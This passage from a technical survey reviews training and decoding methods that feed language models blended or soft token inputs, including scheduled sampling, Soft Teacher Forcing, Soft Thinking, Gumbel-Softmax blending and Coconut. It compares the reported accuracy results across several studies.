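| Soft argmax, $a=1$ | 29.32 | 20.03 |
| Soft argmax, $a=10$ | 29.25 | 19.67 |
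| Soft argmax, $a=1$, gradients through the guesses | 27.60 | 17.93 |
| Soft argmax, $a=10$, gradients through the guesses | 23.29 | 16.02 |

Replacing words with the top guess lowered the German score by nine points, while using averages roughly matched teacher forcing in German and slightly beat it in Japanese. Goyal and colleagues' whole reason for using averages was to pass gradients back through the guesses, but doing so made the results worse. Mihaylova and Martins saw these models deteriorate early in training and suspected that they needed a longer start on true words. *AURAL* (2026) describes a speech model that passes gradients through its predicted inputs, but it also trains on the true inputs at every step and phases in the loss on predicted inputs over the first 500 updates.

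The failure of the top guess is puzzling, because the average lost only 0.4 points at $a=10$, where it should often be close to the top guess. Li and Lu (2021), in *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation*, also replaced true words with top guesses in a second pass, but always kept at least 70% of the true words. Their model scored 31.7 on Romanian–English, slightly above teacher forcing's 31.4. Top guesses therefore don't always lower the score, and how many true words remain may matter as much as whether the replacements are soft.

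In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) repeat the prediction pass on the altered sequence to bring training closer to real use. After a single pass, each guess is based on true words, whereas in use it would be based on earlier guesses. They prove that if every token is a guess and there are as many passes as tokens, the result has the same distribution as text the model samples by itself.

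In practice the extra passes made no difference. When generating dialogue replies, replacing half of the tokens gave 14.55 BLEU with either one pass or ten, compared with an average of 14.11 for teacher forcing. Replacing all of the tokens after one pass gave 5.63. Training with one pass ran at 35 steps per second, compared with 47 for teacher forcing and 0.13 for the original token-by-token method. The method also produced better images, but it didn't help English–German translation, where it scored 28.57 BLEU against 28.74 for teacher forcing.

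### Why scheduled sampling can harm a model

Huszár argued that scheduled sampling, as an improper objective, pushes models to ignore the preceding words. Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by measuring how much each predicted word depended on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. Models trained with scheduled sampling relied more on the source and less on the preceding words. This can be useful in translation, because the source is always correct and the model's own earlier words may not be, but a model that writes freely has no source to rely on.

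They then gave each model the true preceding words at test time. These are BLEU scores for a German–English transformer:

| Training | Continuing its own words | Continuing the true words |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |

Scheduled sampling helped slightly in normal use, but the model had become much worse at continuing a correct translation. Korakakis and Vlachos treat this as forgetting: the model first learns to continue true text, then partly loses the skill as its own guesses replace that text. Their remedy adds a penalty to the scheduled-sampling loss $L_{SS}$,

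$$L_{SS}(\theta) + c \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^*)^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ are the parameters after teacher forcing, $F_j$ estimates how important parameter $j$ was for continuing true text, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. It raised the score in normal use from 34.65 to 35.19.

A similar problem appears in a system that searches a long document for one relevant passage after another. *S²LMR* (2026) reports that training the system on its own predicted passages worked nearly as well as training it on the correct ones, for documents of the length used in training. On longer documents, accuracy fell noticeably faster for the system trained on predicted passages.

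### Soft Teacher Forcing, step by step

Fahes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, keep the true token in the blend. Their method applies to fine-tuning on questions with worked solutions, and each training step runs as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of the question and its true solution.
2. Run the network on them once to get a predicted distribution for every position. Treat these predictions as constants, so that no gradient flows back through them.
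3. At each position $i$ in the solution, use the distribution predicted from the true tokens before it to form a soft token, $e_i^{\text{soft}} = E\,p_{i-1}$. Leave the question unchanged.
4. Draw a mixing weight $\alpha$ at random from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution.
5. Blend the soft token with the true one: $\tilde e_i = \alpha\, e_i^{\text{soft}} + (1-\alpha)\, e_{s_i}$.
6. Run the network again on the blended solution, and train it to predict the true tokens of the solution.

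One variant uses only the five likeliest tokens in step 3 and rescales their weights to sum to 1.

The true token's total weight in the blend is

$$1 - \alpha + \alpha\, p(\text{true token}).$$

When the model is confident and right, the blend is close to the true token for any $\alpha$. The method therefore changes the input most where the model is unsure or wrong, unlike random noise, which disturbs every position equally.

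The Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution is U-shaped, so roughly equal blends are rare. About a third of the draws fall below 0.01, which leaves the true token almost untouched, and another third fall above 0.99, which nearly replaces it with the soft token. Only about a fifth fall between 0.1 and 0.9. The low draws give the model practice on nearly unblended text, which it needs because it will read hard tokens in use. The team drew a new $\alpha$ for every token in two of the four datasets and a single $\alpha$ for each solution in the other two.

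A single extra pass can build all the soft tokens, because each one depends only on the true tokens before it. When the team instead built them in sequence, feeding each soft token back in to produce the next, accuracy fell once the chain grew beyond a few tokens. They suspect that this moves the inputs too far from the true text the model was pretrained on. The drop is consistent with Duckworth and colleagues' finding that extra passes bring no benefit.

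Soft Teacher Forcing is an odd way to address exposure bias, because the model is trained on its guesses about what follows correct text and never on the errors that compound in its own solutions.

### Accuracy on mathematics problems

The team tested the method on four sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and MathQA and AQuA (multiple choice). Ordinary training here means teacher forcing on the same worked solutions. For Gemma2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, average accuracy over five training runs was:

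| Dataset | Test questions | Ordinary training | Soft Teacher Forcing | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 44.70% | 49.28% | 0.0002 |
| MATH | 500 | 14.44% | 16.20% | 0.005 |
| MathQA | 2,985 | 59.86% | 61.49% | 0.058 |
| AQuA | 254 | 38.19% | 42.06% | 0.041 |

These figures are for the top-five variant. The full-vocabulary version scored 48.52% on GSM8K. It also improved on ordinary training by 2.1 to 4.1 points for all seven Gemma, Llama and Mistral models that the team tried on GSM8K. The largest, Gemma2-9B, went from 73.89% to 77.07%.

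The GSM8K result is the most convincing. On MATH and AQuA, the gains amount to about nine or ten questions. The significance tests compare five training runs on the same test questions, so they don't show how much the result would vary with different questions. Fahes and colleagues warn that five runs give unreliable $p$-values.

The length of training matters too. The team tuned the learning rate for ordinary training and reused it unchanged, which if anything favours the baseline. But they let each method have whichever number of training steps gave it the best accuracy. This made a large difference for Gemma3-1B on GSM8K:

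| Training steps | Ordinary training | Soft Teacher Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16.77% | 16.24% |
| 10,000 | 15.63% | 19.38% |
| 15,000 | 16.41% | 17.30% |

At 5,000 steps the new method was slightly worse than ordinary training. It took twice as many steps to reach its best result, but ordinary training didn't benefit from the extra steps. This is consistent with the new method delaying overfitting, although the paper doesn't test that directly.

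### Testing the explanations

The team's other experiments with Gemma2-2B help to separate possible reasons for the gain:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.70% | 14.44% |
| Label smoothing | 41.53% | 15.16% |
| Gaussian noise, best level for each dataset | 45.55% | 14.44% |
| Scheduled sampling with top-five soft tokens | 46.38% | 15.04% |
| Blend with the hidden state | 46.81% | 14.40% |
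| Blend with the top guess | 48.35% | 13.76% |
| Coin toss between true token and top-five soft token | 48.63% | 13.44% |
| Blend with the full distribution | 48.52% | 15.48% |
| Blend with the top five | 49.28% | 16.20% |

Label smoothing, which makes the target less definite instead of the input, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by three points, so the gain from blended inputs on GSM8K doesn't come from discouraging certainty in general. Noise doesn't explain the gain either, since the best of the seven noise levels tested added less than a point on GSM8K and nothing on MATH. NEFTune's large gains from noise were on a different kind of test, in which GPT-4 judged open-ended answers.

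The choice of what to blend with the true token clearly matters, but on GSM8K, blending in only the model's likeliest token, rather than a full distribution, achieved about 80% of the best gain. This input is still a soft token, but it leaves out how the model divided its probability among the other tokens. On MATH, the same method did worse than ordinary training. The extra information in the distribution may therefore matter more on harder problems, but the top-guess and top-five blends differ by only 12 questions out of 500 on MATH.

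Blending in hidden states, which can lie outside the convex hull, worked less well. It still beat ordinary training by two points on GSM8K, but not on MATH.

The experiments on mixing weights complicate the case for blending. Fixed values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 all did clearly worse than random ones. With top-five soft tokens, drawing $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 gave 47.52% on GSM8K, while choosing either the pure true token or the pure soft token with equal probability gave 48.63%. The U-shaped distribution, which favours values of $\alpha$ near 0 and 1, did better than either. Accuracy therefore rose as inputs were more often close to one of the two extremes, but it was lower when there was no blending at all.

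This casts doubt on Fahes and colleagues' claim that their method beat scheduled sampling because it blends tokens instead of replacing them. The coin toss also replaces tokens, yet on GSM8K it closed most of the gap between the two methods. Scheduled sampling raised the share of replaced tokens slowly from zero to a half, while the coin toss replaced half of them throughout, so on GSM8K the schedule may have hurt performance more than replacement did. On MATH the coin toss did worse than scheduled sampling, so replacement may be the larger problem there.

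Full replacement is harder to judge because the model trained on soft tokens alone also used them when it ran, which lowered accuracy in the team's other tests. That model scored 44.70% on GSM8K, the same as ordinary training, and 13.12% on MATH. The team presents these results as evidence that the true token has to stay in the blend. The trials with fixed weights are fairer evidence, since they included $\alpha = 1$.

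None of these experiments measures recovery from mistakes. Researchers could test whether less exposure bias explains the gain by planting errors in partly written solutions, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals, and comparing how the two kinds of model continue. Giving both kinds of model correct partial solutions would show whether Soft Teacher Forcing avoids the forgetting that Korakakis and Vlachos found.

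### Hard tokens still work best when the model runs

A model that has trained on blends might be expected to reason better with blends. The team tested this on GSM8K by running the same models in four ways:

| Input while writing the solution | Ordinary training | Soft Teacher Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tokens | 44.70% | 48.52% |
| Soft tokens | 41.62% | 43.31% |
| Equal blend of the two | 43.99% | 46.50% |
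| Equal blend for one step, then hard tokens | 44.49% | 48.72% |

Soft tokens lowered the specially trained model's score by 5.2 points and the ordinary model's by 3.1, so the training didn't make the model more tolerant of soft input. One likely reason is that each soft token followed true text in training but follows other soft tokens in use. The slight gain from a single blended step is much smaller than the variation between runs. The team therefore recommends ordinary decoding, which keeps the written solution as readable as before.

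Blends can also help at run time in diffusion language models, which fill in blanks over several rounds. Normally, a position that the model leaves blank keeps the same embedding, so the next round starts without the model's previous guesses for it. *Soft-Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) blends the blank's embedding with the embeddings of the most likely guesses, and trains the model to use the blend.

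Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lost in Interpolation* that straight-line averaging is the wrong way to blend tokens, because token embeddings all have roughly the same length and averaging shortens them. They instead move along an arc between the two vectors, which preserves the length. With a 169-million-parameter model and 64 rounds, this reduced the perplexity of the generated text (how surprising another model finds it) to 72.5, compared with 82.6 for straight-line blends and 87.3 without feedback.

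The learned weight on the guesses was only about 3% with straight lines and 6% with arcs. At the measured angle of 73°, a 3% blend of two equally long vectors is only about 2% shorter than either, so the shortening at that step seems too small to explain the difference. But the new method also averages the guesses themselves along the sphere, which gives them more weight in the blend than a shortened straight-line average would have.

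### Costs and missing measurements

Soft Teacher Forcing requires an extra pass through the network at every training step. On Gemma2-2B, this raised the time per step by 42%, from 0.88 to 1.26 seconds, and peak memory by 14%. The extra pass adds relatively little memory because training doesn't have to store its activations for computing gradients. The method doesn't change the time or memory needed to run the finished model.

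All the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The largest model had nine billion parameters, and every task was mathematical. Fahes and colleagues say they did not test instruction following or programming, and suggest trying the method in pretraining. In tasks with many acceptable answers, the model's predictions would be more spread out, so the blends would differ more from the true text.

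The paper measures only accuracy, so it does not show whether the method changes calibration or makes models more robust to altered questions. The image experiments with mixup give little reason to expect that softening only the input would improve calibration much.

Mixing the model's guesses into the target can have the opposite effect to label smoothing. Li and Lu trained a translation model to predict its own top guess as well as the true word. Its sampled translations of the same sentence were then more alike, with an average BLEU overlap of 26.0 instead of 17.5, whereas label smoothing reduced the overlap to 5.2. Training on its own guesses made the model more certain of its wording and its translations slightly better, but the experiment didn't test whether that certainty was justified.

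## Feeding mixtures to models trained only on ordinary tokens

Ordinary language models can take in soft tokens without retraining, but it is doubtful that this improves their reasoning. Fahes and colleagues found that soft tokens lowered an ordinarily trained model's score on school mathematics by three points. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced Soft Thinking in 2025, instead reported higher accuracy and shorter reasoning in much larger models. Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the gain in accuracy. Tests inside the models suggest that this is because the network mostly follows the likeliest token in a blend and drops the others.

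### Soft Thinking step by step

The method changes only the reasoning that a model produces before its answer. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It runs the model to get a probability for every possible next token.
2. It discards unlikely tokens. It keeps at most 30, and only as many as it needs to cover 95% of the probability. It then narrows these to the $n$ likeliest and rescales their weights to sum to 1. The best $n$ was 15 for the model QwQ-32B and 10 for two DeepSeek models.
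3. It feeds the weighted average of their embeddings back as the next input.
4. It checks whether the model has been confident for long enough to stop reasoning.
5. Once the likeliest token is the marker that ends the reasoning, it switches to hard tokens and writes the answer in words.

Zhang and colleagues call the fourth step Cold Stop. It uses the entropy of the predicted distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

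A counter goes up by one at each step where the entropy is below a threshold and resets to zero otherwise. When the counter reaches a set length, the system inserts the end marker itself. The team tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2 and lengths from 128 to 1,024 steps. An entropy of 0.1 nats corresponds to a probability of about 98% on one token and 2% on another.

Cold Stop is needed because the model never saw blended inputs in training. On long problems, the model can start repeating itself until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the entropy of the model's predictions stays low for many steps in a row, which triggers Cold Stop.

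The weights in the mixture matter too. Given an unweighted average of the top five tokens instead, QwQ-32B solved only 2 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. It solved none when given its own hidden states as input without retraining.

### The reported gains

The team compared Soft Thinking with ordinary sampled reasoning on four sets of mathematics and science questions and three sets of programming problems. The lengths count only correct solutions:

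| Model | Maths and science, sampled | Soft Thinking | Change in length | Programming, sampled | Soft Thinking | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.84% | 86.32% | −11.6% | 85.70% | 86.18% | −16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.32% | 83.03% | −22.4% | 83.23% | 84.13% | −19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.31% | 82.42% | −17.9% | 83.14% | 83.84% | −16.3% |

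AIME 2024 accounts for about two thirds of each model's average gain in maths and science. QwQ-32B's accuracy on it rose from 76.88% to 83.33%, or about two more problems solved. The team also tried up to 16 Cold Stop settings, combining four thresholds with four lengths, and reported the best result, so some of the gain could come from choosing a setting that did well by chance.

### Lower scores in a second study

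Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, ran Soft Thinking on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, using Zhang and colleagues' code. They used eight benchmarks: four sets of mathematics problems, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and three sets of programming problems. Average scores were:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampled reasoning | Soft Thinking |
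|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 |

Soft Thinking scored below sampled reasoning on all three. (The eight individual scores for the DeepSeek model average 71.50, not the printed 72.13, which would put it level with greedy decoding.)

The two papers share two models and six benchmarks. Their scores for the DeepSeek model show where they differ:

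| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Sampled, Zhang | Sampled, Wu | Soft Thinking, Zhang | Soft Thinking, Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.08 | 72.08 | 76.66 | 62.00 |
| MATH-500 | 94.50 | 94.50 | 95.00 | 91.60 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 63.10 | 60.60 | 64.64 | 60.10 |
| HumanEval | 97.25 | 97.25 | 97.56 | 86.41 |
| MBPP | 95.13 | 95.13 | 95.33 | 87.93 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.33 | 57.35 | 59.50 | 44.80 |

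The sampled scores are nearly identical, so almost all of the disagreement comes from the soft runs. Both teams used a temperature of 0.6, the same filters and the same maximum length.

### What could explain the disagreement

Cold Stop is the most likely cause. Wu and colleagues don't mention using it, and Zhang and colleagues' results depend on it. Without it, QwQ-32B's soft-token scores in Zhang and colleagues' tests were 73.33% on AIME 2024 and 56.98% on LiveCodeBench, below its sampled scores of 76.88% and 62.00%. These soft-token scores are close to the 76.67% and 57.71% that Wu and colleagues report for the same model. Without Cold Stop, soft tokens lowered accuracy on both benchmarks in both papers.

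Cold Stop may not fully explain the difference from the original results. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran Soft Thinking with Cold Stop on QwQ-32B and got 96.8% on MATH-500, compared with 97.1% for ordinary reasoning, and 76.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.3%. They suspect that numerical precision explains why their figures differ from the original ones. Another possible reason is how the best Cold Stop settings were chosen. They did reproduce some of the saving in length, with reasoning about 7% shorter on MATH-500 and 12% shorter on AIME.

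Two further teams tested Soft Thinking as a baseline for methods of their own: Fu and Luo (2026), in *SeLaR*, and Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoTS*. Fu and Luo averaged five benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues averaged six:

| Study | Model | Greedy | Sampled | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Luo | Qwen3-1.7B | 56.05 | 60.96 | 57.53 |
| Fu and Luo | Qwen3-8B | 75.96 | 79.68 | 76.99 |
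| Fu and Luo | Qwen3-32B | 83.23 | 82.38 | 80.23 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 47.73 | 71.82 | 73.86 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 62.22 | 76.27 | 78.04 |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | 58.13 | 81.85 | 70.21 |

Soft Thinking beat sampling only on the two Qwen3.5 models, whose sampled scores look oddly low. Qwen3.5-4B scored 85.4% on the school word problems of GSM8K, while the older and smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 90.1% in Fu and Luo's tests. Many of the newer model's runs may have got stuck in repetition and never reached an answer. If so, Soft Thinking's 94.9% there may be due more to its stopping rule, Cold Stop, than to the blended inputs. Running greedy or sampled reasoning with the same rule would show whether it is.

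### The network follows one candidate

Zhang and colleagues originally argued for Soft Thinking on the grounds that a blend lets the model explore several lines of reasoning at once. Their example is 43 × 34, where the model splits its probability between multiplying by 4 and multiplying by 30 before settling on 4. This is weak evidence of exploration, because the solution needs both products and the model only has to choose which to compute first.

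Wu and colleagues tested the idea directly. They had QwQ-32B answer the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and collected its predictions at nearly a million steps. At soft steps they ran the network three times: on the whole blend, on the likeliest token alone and on the second likeliest alone. They then compared the resulting predictions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}\Big[P \,\Big\Vert\, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\Big] + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}\Big[Q \,\Big\Vert\, \tfrac{P+Q}{2}\Big],$$

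which is zero when two distributions are equal and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they have no tokens in common. The divergence between the blend and the first candidate was concentrated near zero. Between the blend and the second candidate, it was often close to the maximum.

This result alone doesn't show that the network ignores the second candidate, because most soft tokens in real use are barely mixed and would act like their top token anyway. The team therefore also built more even blends by hand, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, at steps where the top two candidates led to very different predictions. At each layer, they used the logit lens to take the ten most likely tokens for the blend and the five most likely for each candidate alone, so the blend's list had room for both of the others.

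Over the first two or three layers, the blend's list gained tokens from both candidates' lists. In later layers, its overlap with the first candidate's list rose to 100%, while its overlap with the second's fell but stayed above zero because the two candidates' lists shared some tokens. If outputs combined linearly, as the derivation of Soft Thinking assumes, the second candidate's continuations would keep 40% of the probability. Instead, the network seems to amplify the first candidate's modest lead until it is decisive.

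The next prediction therefore contains mostly continuations of the top candidate, and the most likely of these dominates the next blend. Reasoning that starts from the second candidate rarely lasts more than one step, so the model follows much the same path as greedy decoding. To check this, Wu and colleagues joined the top tokens from each soft step into a text and compared it with a greedy solution. They used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Soft Thinking was much closer to the greedy text than sampled reasoning was, though the similarity decreased as the texts got longer.

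Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, which could explain the lower scores. This fits the DeepSeek model, where Soft Thinking and greedy decoding scored about the same and sampling did far better. But on QwQ-32B, greedy decoding slightly beat sampling and Soft Thinking scored 2.6 points below greedy, so the blending itself may have done some harm there.

The results don't contradict the proofs that a transformer can search many branches at once, since those proofs use specially chosen or trained weights. Wu and colleagues think that predicting one token at a time, together with the transformer's design, biases ordinary models towards a single line of reasoning.

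### Half apple, half banana

Results are more mixed for blends of similar words. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a question with a point on the straight line between two embeddings, such as those for "apples" and "bananas". They tested six unmodified models, including Llama 3. As the point moved from apples to bananas, Llama 3's answer to whether the blend was red shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no", while its answer to whether the blend was a fruit stayed "yes" throughout.

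Several models answered "green", rather than red or yellow, when asked for the most common colour of a near-even blend. Kawamura and colleagues' finding that outputs combine multiplicatively would explain this. Suppose a model gives apples 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow, and gives bananas the same figures with red and yellow swapped. Averaging the two gives 37.5% each for red and yellow and 25% for green. Multiplying the two probabilities for each colour, taking square roots and rescaling gives about 40% for green and 30% each for red and yellow. Green ranks first because it is fairly plausible for both fruits.

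Marro and colleagues also tested 50 pairs of objects with 200 yes/no questions. In about 21% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some point on the line was outside the range between its two end values by at least 0.05, which could not happen if the response were linear.

These smooth transitions are compatible with Wu and colleagues' results because the answer usually changed over a short part of the line. On a scale where a steady change scores 1, the steepest part of the transition averaged 6.2. At that steepness, a 60/40 blend can already give nearly the same answer as the more heavily weighted word alone. The two studies also used different blends, since apples and bananas fit the same sentences, whereas Wu and colleagues chose candidates that led to very different continuations.

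Models can even follow a blend of whole instructions. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, stretched dozens of differently worded prompts to the same length and averaged their embeddings. On five tests of sentiment and emotion, the blended prompt scored 2 to 4 points higher than the average single prompt in each of three models. But all the prompts described the same task, and the models were given ten worked examples, so this is easier than blending competing steps in an argument.

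### Adding randomness back

If Soft Thinking fails because it is too greedy, adding randomness should help. Wu and colleagues did this with the *Gumbel-Softmax* trick. For predicted probabilities $\pi_i$, the new weights are

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((g_k + \log \pi_k)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i),$$

where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The noise $g_i$ has a useful property: token $i$ gets the largest weight with probability exactly $\pi_i$. The leading token is therefore an ordinary random sample, but the other candidates stay in the blend. The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft the blend is.

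The earlier distribution gave 0.6 to *tea*, 0.3 to *coffee* and 0.1 to *water*. If the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3, then at $\tau = 0.5$ the weights become about 30%, 68% and 1%. *Coffee* now has the most weight, as it will in 30% of draws, and the network will probably continue from it. Plain Soft Thinking would always give *tea* the most weight.

The team also tried drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the model's prediction. The average scores were:

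| Model | Sampled reasoning | Soft Thinking | With Dirichlet noise | With Gumbel-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 72.13 | 78.36 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 80.06 | 81.39 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.12 | 83.41 |

Gumbel-Softmax recovered everything that Soft Thinking had lost and scored slightly higher than sampled reasoning. The last two averages in its column again don't match the individual scores, which average 83.63 and 84.62. With the recalculated averages, it beats sampling by 1.1 to 1.6 points. About half of QwQ-32B's gain over sampling comes from GPQA-Diamond, where it answered roughly ten more of the 198 questions correctly.

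Most of the recovery probably comes from the randomness, because sampled hard tokens are random too and do almost as well. Blending could have added at most the remaining point or so. Dirichlet noise did less well, which the team attributes to settings that made the weights random enough also making them nearly hard, while softer settings stayed too close to the original prediction.

Random blends also give a different solution on each attempt. In tests with Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Gumbel-style blends had a higher pass@k than hard tokens on MATH-500 at every $k$ from 1 to 32. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) gets variety by sampling several tokens at each step and mixing their embeddings. In reinforcement learning, *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses Gumbel noise, while Butt and colleagues use Gaussian noise.

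### Keeping the sampled token dominant

Other methods sample a hard token as usual and add only a little of the distribution to it. In Mixture of Inputs, Zhuang and colleagues set the weight of token $i$ to

$$w_i = \frac{H\,p_i + (\beta + 1 - H)\,y_i}{\beta + 1},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ controls how much the sampled token counts. $H$ is the entropy of the prediction divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Since real predictions involve only a few plausible tokens, $H$ is usually small. For QwQ-32B, with a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, the 0.6/0.3/0.1 distribution has an $H$ of about 0.075. At $\beta = 1$ the prediction then gets a weight of under 4%, so the input stays very close to a hard token.

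The team compared this with ordinary sampling and with "Direct Mixture", which feeds back the whole distribution. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Direct Mixture | Mixture of Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.86 | 60.96 | 74.15 |
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 53.09 | 46.97 | 55.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40.09 | 41.36 | 41.65 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 58.28 | 47.90 | 60.33 |

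Direct Mixture did worst on programming, where Nemotron's score fell from 39.9% to 16.0%. The model writes a sampled token at each step, but its next input doesn't record which token that was, so its later code can conflict with what it has already written. Soft Thinking avoids this problem by writing its answers in hard tokens.

Mixture of Inputs gained 1.8 points on average. On two of the benchmarks, the team picked the best settings for each method separately, and Mixture of Inputs had an extra parameter to tune. The average gain on those two was 2.3 points, compared with 1.3 on the two benchmarks with fixed settings. Mixture of Inputs also did better in nearly all cases when the team averaged over every setting, so tuning doesn't explain the whole gain.

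CoTS, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, adjusts the blend at each step according to how close the top two candidates are. If their probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the next input is

$$\tilde e = (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{sampled}} + \alpha\, e_{\text{soft}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{p_2}{p_1 + p_2}.$$

$\alpha$ is at most one half because $p_2$ can't exceed $p_1$, so the sampled token always keeps at least half of the weight. This limits how far the input can differ from ordinary text. In the drinks example, $\alpha$ is one third, and if the system samples *tea*, *tea* has a total weight of 87% in the blend. On Qwen3.5-9B, $\alpha$ averaged only 0.042, because at most steps one token was much more likely than the others.

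Compared with sampling, CoTS raised average accuracy from 71.8% to 77.7% on Qwen3.5-4B, from 76.3% to 81.5% on Qwen3.5-9B and from 81.9% to 86.8% on Gemma-4-12B. The 9B model scored 79.0% with $\alpha$ fixed at its average value, and 78.5% with $\alpha = p_2/p_1$, which lets the soft token replace the sampled one entirely.

These gains need replication, because earlier methods have done better in the papers that proposed them than in later ones. One such method is Fu and Luo's SeLaR, which uses soft tokens only at uncertain steps and pushes them away from the most likely token. It beat sampling on all three models in their own tests, by up to 3.9 points, but fell below sampling on all three in Yu and colleagues' tests, by 5 to 13 points.

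The main CoTS results also come from a single random seed. Four seeds on Gemma-4-12B gave averages from 81.1% to 83.3% over three years of AIME problems, and the main results came from the highest-scoring seed. Neither of the two ablations replaced the soft part of the input with random noise of the same size, so any small disturbance might have worked equally well.

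## Supervised training and pretraining with continuous reasoning steps

Models trained only on ordinary tokens mostly follow the most likely token in a blend, so researchers have tried teaching models to reason in vectors. Coconut, the best-known method, fine-tunes a model to replace its written reasoning steps with hidden states that are fed back as input. It did well on logic puzzles but worse than written reasoning on mathematics, and later methods have closed only part of that gap in larger models. Other methods build the feedback into pretraining. This produces better models for the same number of parameters or amount of text, but the advantage is smaller or absent for the same amount of compute.

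### Coconut's staged curriculum

After reading the question, a Coconut model uses its last layer's hidden state as the next input instead of choosing a token. It repeats this a fixed number of times, then writes its answer in ordinary tokens. These hidden states are not averages of token embeddings, so they aren't soft tokens.

Hao and colleagues train the model in stages, starting from questions with written solutions. In one problem, John cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. It grows half an inch a month and each cut costs $100, so how much does he pay per year? With two vectors for each deleted step, training goes as follows:

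| Stage | Vectors | Written steps that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 4 | 6 | None, only the answer |

If $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the tokens that remain at a given stage and $h_1, \dots, h_n$ the vectors, the loss is

$$-\sum_i \log p(r_i \mid q, h_1, \dots, h_n, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

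This loss trains each vector only to help the model predict the text that follows, so the vector need not encode the step it replaced.

### Results by task

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on the school word problems of GSM8K and on two sets of logic questions about invented categories ("every yumpus is a lorpus"). ProsQA, the harder of the two, requires finding a path through a graph with many false branches. Accuracy was:

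| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Stages, with nothing in place of deleted steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Stages, with a "pause" token for each vector | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. But a model trained through the same stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps, scored within 1.5 points of Coconut, so nearly all of the gain came from the curriculum rather than the vectors. The vectors mattered more on GSM8K, where Coconut scored ten points higher than the version with pause tokens. Coconut scored nine points below written reasoning there, but took about a third of the time per problem.

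GSM8K accuracy rose as the number of vectors per step increased from zero to one to two, then fell slightly at three. With three vectors, the training loss spiked when the last written steps were removed.

### Larger models

Hao and colleagues also tried Coconut on two Llama models, with one vector per step. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 26.0% with answer-only training to 31.7% with Coconut for the three-billion-parameter model, but only from 42.2% to 43.6% for the eight-billion-parameter model. They suggest that larger models are harder to switch to vectors because they have had so much pretraining on language.

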